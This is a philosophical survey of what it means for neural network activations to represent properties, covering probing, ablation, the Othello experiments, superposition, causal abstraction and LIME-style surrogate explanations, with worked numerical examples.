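In the loose sense common in machine learning, every activation in a network is a representation. If two networks both rely on a form number, some of their activations presumably carry that number, but all the others count as representations too. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, objects that explanations of a network's behaviour usually need a narrower sense. If an engineer says that a language model misjudged a sentence because it mistook a noun for a verb, she means that something inside the model stood for the word's part of speech, and that the model would have done better if that thing had been in a different state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, similarly objects that if every step between input and output is a representation, saying that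 a model has representations only tells us that it has such steps.

### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In a network, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit (also called a neuron) or a pattern of activation across many, and the content might be income, a part of speech or a dog's head. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. In 2020, for example, Chris Olah and colleagues used it for parts of the network when they wrote that weights connect features, and for parts of dogs when they wrote that some neurons recognise dog-related features.

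An engineer can correctly identify the vehicle of a representation but misidentify its content. For example, she may find the activation that a bank's decisions depend on but label it "income" when it tracks postcode.

Harding treats the vehicle as the whole pattern of activations over a task's inputs, because a single activation isn't enough to make one. If a unit's activation is 9 for one applicant, nobody can tell what the 9 means without knowing how the unit responds to other applicants.

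### Three criteria and their tests

Harding proposes that such a pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do its task, and if the pattern could be wrong about the property in a particular case. She took these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and doesn't offer them as a strict definition. Two later papers, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), both use her criteria. Harding's main contribution was to give each criterion a test.

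The test for information is a probe, a separate and usually small model that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. Suppose half of the bank's applicants earn more than £30,000, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If a unit is either high or low, and a guess based on it is right nine times in ten in both cases, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits. An imperfect probe can only underestimate this figure, so a successful probe is good evidence that the information is there.

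If a probe can predict a property from a network's activations, that is good evidence only that the activations contain information about the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that the activations a language model such as BERT computes for a sentence hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property, and under this assumption it doesn't lose any. A powerful enough probe could therefore do the grammatical analysis by itself. Some researchers guard against this by rejecting any kind of probe that can also memorise randomly assigned labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing* opposes such restrictions because extracting a property and learning to compute it are the same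 in terms of information. That seems correct, but it means that very little is excluded if activations count as representing any property they hold information about.

An ablation tests whether a system uses information by removing it from the activation and checking whether the system does worse. The hard part is removing only that information. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". To find out whether it relies on an internal record of which nouns are singular, a researcher can edit the activations until probes can no longer recover that record. If BERT then rates the two verbs about equally, it may have been relying on the record. But the same activations also carry information about the sentence's structure, and if the edit scrambled that too, BERT might have failed to identify which noun was the subject. To rule this out,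 Harding requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same results before and after the edit. She also requires the edit to work against every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, because information that one probe can't recover may still be available to those layers.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by changing what an activation indicates. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can edit the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the activation was misrepresenting the word. This differs from activations carrying no information about parts of speech, because then there would be nothing to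 correct.

Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but drops the third. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation doesn't always lead to failure. He adds that someone who systematically misreads an accurate map will fail. These are good objections to the idea that accuracy alone explains success, but they don't count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that a representation can be wrong, as the Toronto map is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the third criterion redundant, but only for identifying beliefs.

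Yetman also disagrees with Harding about scope. Harding's criteria apply relative to a task, so a pattern might represent grammatical number for choosing verbs without representing it for anything else. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from any point to any other, and that an internal representation should likewise explain behaviour across tasks. He requires the state to enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. This makes a claim of representation more useful, but testing only one task isn't enough to establish it.

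### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Tested on ordinary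 games, this copy still made only 0.02 per cent illegal predictions. It can't have memorised the missing games, although different games can lead to the same position.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of errors at the seventh of the model's eight layers.

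| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| Non-linear (a small network) | 26.2 | 1.7 |

The comparison with the untrained model matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. On the untrained model, the non-linear probe does only slightly better than the linear one, so it can't be computing the board by itself. This is strong evidence that the trained model meets the information criterion.

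For the other two criteria, Li and colleagues edited the activations. If there was a white disc on E6, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black and the rest of the board as before. Each step moved the activations x in the direction that most reduced the gap L between the probe's output and the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

The constant α sets the size of the step. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use information from before the change. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and concluded that the board information has a causal role and can be used to control the output.

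This edit is at least as good a test of use as an ablation in Harding's sense. If the later layers ignored the board information, editing E6 should not shift the predictions towards moves that are legal only with a black disc there. The edit also shows that the state can misrepresent the board, since afterwards the state is wrong about E6 and the model's moves suit the wrong position. A more natural case of misrepresentation would be an illegal prediction that became legal once someone corrected a square, but this model makes very few illegal predictions. The main gap is in the controls, because the edit followed a single probe and may have changed other information that the probe didn't measure.

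A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the same model does have linear representations. Both findings can be right, because a linear probe's success depends on the labels it has to predict. Suppose the activations record whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can then read off "own" or "opponent's". To predict black or white, it must also account for whose turn it is, because "own" means black on one turn and white on the next. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right answer in all four cases. Li and colleagues may therefore have found the right vehicle but described its content in terms that don't suit the model.

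Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal model of the board. It shows that the original result wasn't peculiar to one architecture, but agreement between models is evidence only of what information they carry. The evidence that they use this information still comes from editing activations.

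### From neurons to directions

The simplest vehicle would be a single neuron that responds to a single thing. Researchers have found neurons that seem to work like this, but also many that are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cats' faces, furry legs and the fronts of cars.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to record three features, and gives each feature its own direction:

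cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

text = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations for a picture are the sum of the directions for the features it contains. The first neuron now responds to all three features, so you can't tell much about the picture from that neuron's activation alone. A later layer can measure how much "cat" there is by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adding up the results. A picture of a cat scores 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, and the layer can ignore negative scores. If a picture contains all three features, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the result for an empty picture. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

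This is why many researchers now look for meaningful directions in activation space instead of assigning a meaning to each neuron. A common method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation pattern by adding a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction, or feature, is a candidate vehicle, and researchers guess at its content by looking at the inputs that activate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists must posit to explain what they observe. The comparison suggests that a feature might not be real. Even a real feature might not be general, since Yetman cites evidence that networks can also store individual training examples in superposition.

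Superposition also makes ablations harder to interpret. To erase "cat" in the example above, a researcher would set the first neuron to 0. The activations for a car then become (0, 0.87), and the car score falls from 1 to about 0.75. In two dimensions, three directions can't all be at right angles, so removing one disturbs at least one of the others. This is true of any layer with more features than dimensions, so ablations there can meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone only approximately.

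### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a hypothesis about a whole computation instead of one property. They write a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the hierarchical-equality task, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same internal relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown, because both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and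 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

They also built a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm. With inputs of 0 or 1, its first hidden layer is

p₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and p₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

q₁ = max(x₃ − x₄, 0) and q₂ = max(x₄ − x₃, 0)

If the first pair match, p₁ and p₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So B₁ corresponds to whether p₁ equals p₂, and B₂ to whether q₁ equals q₂. Writing p for p₁ + p₂ and q for q₁ + q₂, we can condense the remaining layers into one line, in which an output of 0 means yes:

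y = max(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q), 0)

Now give the network a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair. Then p = 0 and q = 1, so y = 0.01 and the answer is no. Next, run it on another input whose first pair differ, copy p₁ and p₂ from that run, and paste them into the first run. The algorithm predicts that the answer should change to yes, because both pairs now count as different. In the network p and q are both 1, so y = 0, which means yes. This kind of transplant is an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every permitted intervention i passes the same test:

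τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other.

Matches are harder to find in trained networks. In one that had learned the task from examples, researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the layer in terms of directions instead of individual neurons.

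The three criteria apply easily to B₂. It carries information about whether the two faces have the same expression, and the algorithm uses it to reach the answer. If someone sets it to 0 while both faces are smiling, it misrepresents them. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the matching part of the network inherits this content because it plays the same causal role as B₂.

They also notice a difficulty about error. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it treats as the same although they differ. Another algorithm, with that exception written into it, matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the response is correct. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we must prefer the algorithm that fits slightly less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the network belongs to a larger system that treats such responses as errors.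 Baker and colleagues' example of a brain region that responds to electrical sockets as if they were faces raises the same issue.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Rotations are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow all reversible maps, every algorithm for a task is, under fairly weak assumptions, a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

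The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole input from the activations and work out what value the algorithm's variable should have. The other is that every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer. So after an intervention, the map can pick a state that makes the later layers produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map does the computing, and the network merely supplies a code for the inputs and a way to reach each output. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can, that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order, and that it solves the task.)

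Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They scored each map by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the hierarchical-equality task, a non-linear map scored more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights. In another task, a language model is given text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply "Juana" as the recipient. Non-linear maps aligned a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly with untrained models. An untrained model can't have learned the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence that a network has learned it.

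The results look more informative with linear maps, which reached near-perfect scores only in the fully trained language model. Their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But restricting the method to linear maps means it will miss any information that networks store in other ways, while without a restriction it finds every algorithm in every network.

### How to restrict the mapping

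Researchers could keep to linear maps, usually on the grounds that later layers can easily read information that is available as a weighted sum. They disagree about how often this restriction misses something. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept that small recurrent networks do this when they learn to repeat sequences, but say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If they are right, the restriction is a reasonable working rule for those models, although researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find the exceptions.

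Harding's account of probes suggests a more principled limit. A probe is supposed to stand in for how the later layers use an activation, so it shouldn't be able to compute anything they can't. If a single linear layer follows the activation, only linear probes qualify. One could limit alignment maps in the same way. Harding regards exactly which probes to permit as an open problem. The limit may also be very weak for an early layer, because many non-linear layers come after it.

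Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave the definition of implementation unrestricted and set a stricter standard for explanations. When a network matches an algorithm through a contrived map, we still learn how to control the network, so they are willing to say that it implements the algorithm. But we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child really uses the two-step algorithm, she should manage pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. Likewise, researchers should test whether a map found with one kind of input still works with another. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

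This seems the best of the replies, but the new cases have to differ in kind from the ones used to fit the maps. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on held-out examples, and the maps for untrained networks still did well because those examples were of the same kind as the ones used for fitting. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the contrived maps were to find. The reversible networks that Sutter and colleagues used failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, but for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ they worked almost perfectly at every layer of the trained network.

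### What gives a state its content

Harding's tests check whether a given label, such as "noun" or "income", fits a state inside the network. They don't explain why the state has that content and not a related one. Theories of content are meant to explain this, and philosophers have begun to apply them to language models.

According to informational theories, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with or what causes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that nothing special prevents language models from representing the world on such a theory, since probes show that their activations carry information about it. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining, so if representing were just carrying information, misrepresentation would be impossible. Defining information as mutual information avoids this problem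 because it allows exceptions, but a state then represents everything it correlates with. In the Othello model, for example, the state that carries information about the board also carries information about the preceding moves.

Theories based on function narrow this down by appealing to what the state is for. For Nicholas Shea, representations are internal states that stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and that take part in internal processes serving a task the system has settled on through evolution or learning. The Othello model's training favoured whatever helped it to predict legal moves, and the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal, so there is a good reason to choose the board as the content. A theory of this kind also gives another answer to Sutter and colleagues. No learning has shaped an untrained network, so its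 states have no function and represent nothing, however well a map fits them. Less plausibly, the theory also implies that if someone happened to type in exactly the weights of a trained network, the resulting network would represent nothing either.

It is also unclear which function to use for a language model. Developers first train it to predict text and then usually train it further for other purposes, and it can learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. If its function is to predict text, its states may represent only facts about text. Yetman argues that language models have representations but deliberately leaves open whether these concern text or the world.

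According to structural theories, a system's internal states can represent something by sharing its structure. A set of activations might represent colours, for instance, because the relations among them correspond to the relations among the colours. Yetman discusses an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names and then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then reassigned the names systematically, so that each code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the names at random. This is good evidence that the model relied on the structure of the colour space and hadn't simply memorised pairs of codes and names.

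The same result shows why structure alone can't determine content. The rotated names preserve all the relevant relations, so those relations don't determine which point is red. In the experiment, the sixty examples determined that. A structural theory therefore needs something more to connect the structure to its target, just as isomorphism accounts of scientific models did.

Correspondences are also easy to find, so structural theorists usually require that the system exploit them. Artiga (2024) explains that philosophers introduced structural representation to pick out processes that are hard to explain without appeal to representations, and an unused resemblance wouldn't pick out such a process. *Mallory: Representation in LLMs*, a post on the Brains Blog, makes a related distinction between the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary and the number that the system's operations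 are sensitive to. A layer of 512 neurons can vary along 512 dimensions, but if later layers respond to only ten of them, a resemblance in the other 502 doesn't help the system do anything.

Whether a state is mistaken can depend on which theory we choose. Suppose an applicant exaggerates her income on the form, and an activation in the bank's network matches the figure she wrote. The activation is correct if its content is the figure on the form, which is its immediate cause, but it misrepresents her income if its content is what she actually earns, perhaps because training retained it for being connected with people's ability to repay. Ablating the activation would give the same result whichever content it has, since the later layers respond to it in the same way whether or not she told the truth.

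## Does an explanation represent the model it explains?

A bank can change the debt entered for an applicant and rerun its network as often as it likes, whereas it can't observe how the applicant herself would have fared with less debt. People who explain networks therefore have better access to what they study than most scientists do. But a network's function is far too long to read, so any explanation short enough to read must leave most of it out. Critics think that what remains is often just a story about the network. Defenders think it can be a simplified model of the network, like a physicist's equations for a gas.

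### How LIME builds a surrogate

Much of the argument concerns LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains one prediction at a time. It doesn't use the model's internals, so it works on any model that someone can run.

LIME starts by making altered copies of the input. For a text it deletes words at random, and for a photograph it greys out patches. It runs the model being explained on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the copies and their outputs, counting errors more heavily on copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

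Write f for the black box, x for the input, and g for a candidate from a family G of simple models. LIME looks for the g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For a weighted sum, the mismatch is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a simplified description of each copy, such as a list of the words still in it. The weight of a copy depends on its distance D from the original:

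πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The user also chooses how many features the surrogate may have. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten patches for photographs.

"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", which introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier had learned a shortcut, which testing on held-out posts hadn't exposed. Anyone with the classifier can check the explanation by deleting "Posting"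 and seeing whether the output changes.

### A surrogate for a product

Suppose a black box calculates yearly interest by multiplying a debt x₁, in tens of thousands of pounds, by an interest rate x₂, in per cent. Its output f = x₁x₂ is in hundreds of pounds. An applicant who owes £10,000 at 2 per cent is at the point (1, 2), where the output is 2, or £200.

To explain this output without knowing the formula, we can move each input up or down by 0.1 and run the model:

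f(0.9, 1.9) = 1.71 and f(0.9, 2.1) = 1.89

f(1.1, 1.9) = 2.09 and f(1.1, 2.1) = 2.31

The four copies are equally far from the original, so they get equal weight. Their average is 2. Raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the average output from 1.80 to 2.20, which is a slope of 2. Doing the same with x₂ raises it from 1.90 to 2.10, a slope of 1. The best-fitting weighted sum is therefore

g = 2 + 2(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 2)

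| Debt and rate | Surrogate g | Black box f |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 2.1) | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| (3, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| (4, 1) | 7 | 4 |

In this case we can say exactly what the surrogate gets wrong, because a little algebra gives

f − g = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 2)

The surrogate leaves out how the effect of the debt depends on the rate. Near the applicant both brackets are small, so their product, the error, is tiny. If only one input changes, the error is zero however large the change. For example, both f and g give 20 for a debt of £100,000 at 2 per cent. So "accurate nearby" only roughly describes where this surrogate is accurate.

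The ranking of the inputs by slope also depends on the point and the units. At (1, 2), debt's slope is twice the rate's, but at (4, 1) another £10,000 of debt adds 1 to the output and another percentage point on the rate adds 4. Even at (1, 2), debt would rank below the rate if it were measured in thousands of pounds, because its slope would be only 0.2.

The weights also depend on the kind of change. For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues switch features on and off instead of changing them slightly. If "off" means zero here, removing either the debt or the rate brings the interest to zero, and any fit that treats the two removals alike will give them equal weights. "Debt counts twice as much" is then correct for small changes, and "they count equally" is correct for removal. The weights need a key that says which change they describe, as the shipbuilder's towing-tank measurements did.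 An applicant who gets a bar chart without one can't tell which claim the bank is making.

The surrogate represents the black box on most philosophical accounts of scientific models. The bank uses it to stand for the black box, and people can draw conclusions from it, which can be false. It represents only how outputs depend on inputs, and no part of it stands for a hidden layer. At (3, 4) it is still a representation of the black box, though an inaccurate one. The serious disagreement is about how accurate an explanation needs to be.

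### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Part of her case is that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because a surrogate that agreed with the original on every input would compute the same function and make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that disagrees with the original on some inputs is wrong about those inputs, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

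Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask only for local fidelity, a good match near the input being explained, and Rudin's dilemma applies less to that goal. If the bank's network, like the one that predicted the pendulum, computes a weighted sum within each region of its inputs, a surrogate can match its score exactly throughout the applicant's region. The bank would still need the network for applicants in other regions. But the applicant's region may be very small, and nobody has told the applicant where it ends.

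The same reply works against a more recent version of the dilemma. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) hold that if a surrogate model were completely faithful to the model it explains, the explained model would be interpretable and not a black box. They conclude that a surrogate is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But a surrogate can be entirely accurate about one part of a model that no one can understand as a whole, and anyone who can run that model can at least estimate the surrogate's accuracy.

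Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different variables, is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objected that this model was itself a surrogate, and that race might have improved its fit only because COMPAS treats age in a way that a simple formula couldn't reproduce.

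An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a court's system gives 10 points to anyone under 30 and 4 points to everyone else, and ignores which group they belong to. In the records, everyone in group A happens to be 20 or 60, and everyone in group B is 40. Now take the surrogate

score = 10 − 0.15 × age + 3 (if the person is in group A)

The surrogate gives 10 for the 20-year-olds and 4 for the 40- and 60-year-olds, so it reproduces every score in the records. Readers will wrongly conclude from it that belonging to group A adds three points to a defendant's score. Checking the surrogate against the records won't reveal the error, but running the system on a 40-year-old from group A will, because the system gives 4 and the surrogate gives 7.

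ProPublica couldn't run COMPAS on defendants of its choice. A bank that applies LIME to its own network can, and LIME fits its surrogate to the results of deliberate changes, so it is less likely to make this particular mistake. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest against surrogates that people fit to past outputs. (Even if she is right about COMPAS, that doesn't show that it is fair. A score can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group than about another.)

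### Approximate models and the demand for truth

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) accept that surrogates are wrong in some cases and compare them with the approximate models scientists use. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics for most of their work because they know roughly where it is inaccurate, at very large and very small scales.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between properties of a model that correspond to its target, properties that don't, and properties for which nobody knows. In the interest example, the surrogate's slope of 2 corresponds to how the black box responds to small changes in this applicant's debt. The constancy of the surrogate's slopes doesn't correspond to the black box, whose slopes change from point to point. Without the formula, we wouldn't know whether the surrogate held at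 (3, 4). To trust an approximation, a person has to know which of its properties fall into each group. Experts sometimes do, and they can then use a surrogate to answer many "what if" questions. A lay person who receives the same surrogate as "the explanation" may well apply it where it fails.

They also describe a trade-off between how simple a surrogate is, how large a domain it covers, and how accurate it is there. Adding the term (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 2) to our surrogate would make it accurate everywhere, but it would no longer give each feature a single number. Adding interaction terms is easy with two inputs, but a hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, and features can also interact in threes and fours.

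In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that XAI should aim at understanding instead of explanation. On the traditional view in philosophy of science, an explanation has to be true, since otherwise the phlogiston theory would explain why things burn. A true explanation of a network's decision would require access to the causes that produced it, and knowing the weights and the architecture doesn't let anyone trace a decision to particular paths through the hidden layers. Many philosophers think that understanding, by contrast, tolerates some falsehood. Moderates require the central claims to be true, while Catherine Elgin thinks that understanding can rest on what she calls "felicitous falsehoods".

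Páez gives up on truth too early. If the bank reruns its network with £1,000 less debt and the decision changes, then "you would have got the loan if you had owed £1,000 less" is true of the network, and the bank can establish this without tracing paths. But nobody can provide an explanation that is true, complete and short. Páez also mentions randomness in networks, but he means randomness in data selection, training and evaluation. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and an ordinary network gives the same application the same score each time.

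Some surrogates also seem able to meet the moderate standard. In the interest example, the central claim might be that, in the units we chose, a small change in debt has twice the effect of an equal change in the rate. That claim is true, and the suggestion that the black box adds its inputs together is false but peripheral. But moving from explanation to understanding doesn't settle which claims are central.

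### Fleisher on idealisation

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the worry as what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, surrogates probably don't provide much understanding, because they compute a different function from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. Some critics go further and say surrogates produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having understood.

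Fleisher grants both faults but argues that they don't prevent understanding, because successful scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as though they didn't interact. A model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These idealisations are deliberate, and most philosophers agree that the models help people understand gases and bats better.

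Fleisher distinguishes an idealisation from a plain mistake by looking for three benefits. An idealisation can make a model simple enough for people to follow. It can show what makes no difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions between molecules to zero. It can also focus attention on one causal pattern by leaving out others that are real. The bat model, for example, leaves out population size, which does affect evolution, because including it would hide the benefit of returning favours. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME. Its weighted sum is easy to follow, greying out most of a photograph shows which parts didn't matter, and considering only small changes focuses the explanation on the ones that an applicant could realistically make.

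The comparison is weakest on the difference between flagging and focusing. A zero in the gas law means that the interactions make almost no difference, while an omission in the bat model means that the factor makes a difference but isn't of interest. When LIME gives a feature no weight, it could mean either. If twelve features influenced a decision and the user allowed ten, LIME will drop two because of the limit, not because they were negligible. The applicant can't tell those two from features that the network ignores.

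Fleisher treats the three benefits as evidence of idealisation only when a model is otherwise successful, for example in its predictions, since a simple, false model is trivial to write. He admits that LIME and rival methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes, with good reason, that no objection of principle rules surrogates out. He is stricter about what an institution owes the people it judges. If a bank tells an applicant that her low income was the reason for its decision, that must be what drove it, or the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

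### Páez on toy surrogates

Páez's later paper, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses surrogates for a whole model, such as short decision trees and rule lists. He compares them with toy models in science, such as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, but doesn't think the surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses.

Galilean idealisations are distortions that scientists introduce to make a calculation possible and hope to remove once they have better methods. Removing the distortions from a surrogate would just give back the black box. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the true causes of a phenomenon. Páez objects that surrogates don't do this, because many different ones can fit equally well, whereas the set of factors that really made a difference should be unique. He concludes that toy surrogates are tools that help particular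 people use and manipulate the target model and work out what it would do in other cases. They have to approximate its performance reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people understand them.

That is a sensible account of what surrogates are for, but the argument about uniqueness has a gap. Páez says there is no known ground truth to check surrogates against. But a surrogate's target is the black box, and anyone who can run the black box can see its outputs. Two surrogates that agree on the records can disagree about a 40-year-old in group A, and running the system shows which is right. The records don't settle which surrogate to choose, but there can still be a fact about which variables the system uses.

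His examples also include a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only their age and any previous failure to appear in court, and on 165,000 cases it did about as well as a complex model with 64 features. But its designers fitted it to data about defendants, so it is an alternative to the complex model rather than a representation of it. When a checklist does as well, Rudin recommends that the court use it instead. A decision tree for diabetes risk fits his account better, because its designers extracted it from a black box. It predicted less well than the original, but people could use it to answer questions about which groups of patients were at high risk.

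### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive one, and contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so the presence of falsehoods can't distinguish a successful idealisation from a deceptive one.

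In her five-part framework, researchers state the purpose of the explanation, the practice of idealisation they follow, the ideals behind that practice, and the rules that turn those ideals into tests. They then check what users take away from the explanation. The purpose limits what the explanation may distort. If the purpose is only to win users' trust, it sets hardly any limit, since a false explanation might win their trust just as well.

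Sullivan supposes that XAI follows a minimalist practice, which distorts only what makes no difference, and proposes three rules for testing it. Let b be the black box and e the explanation.

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of them that e treats as irrelevant. Removing those features mustn't change the decision.
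- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Rudin says that no useful surrogate can meet the Map standard. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85 per cent of cases, and LIME often scored lower. Prob is a weaker standard. It may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but an applicant wants the actual reason she was refused, not the most probable one.

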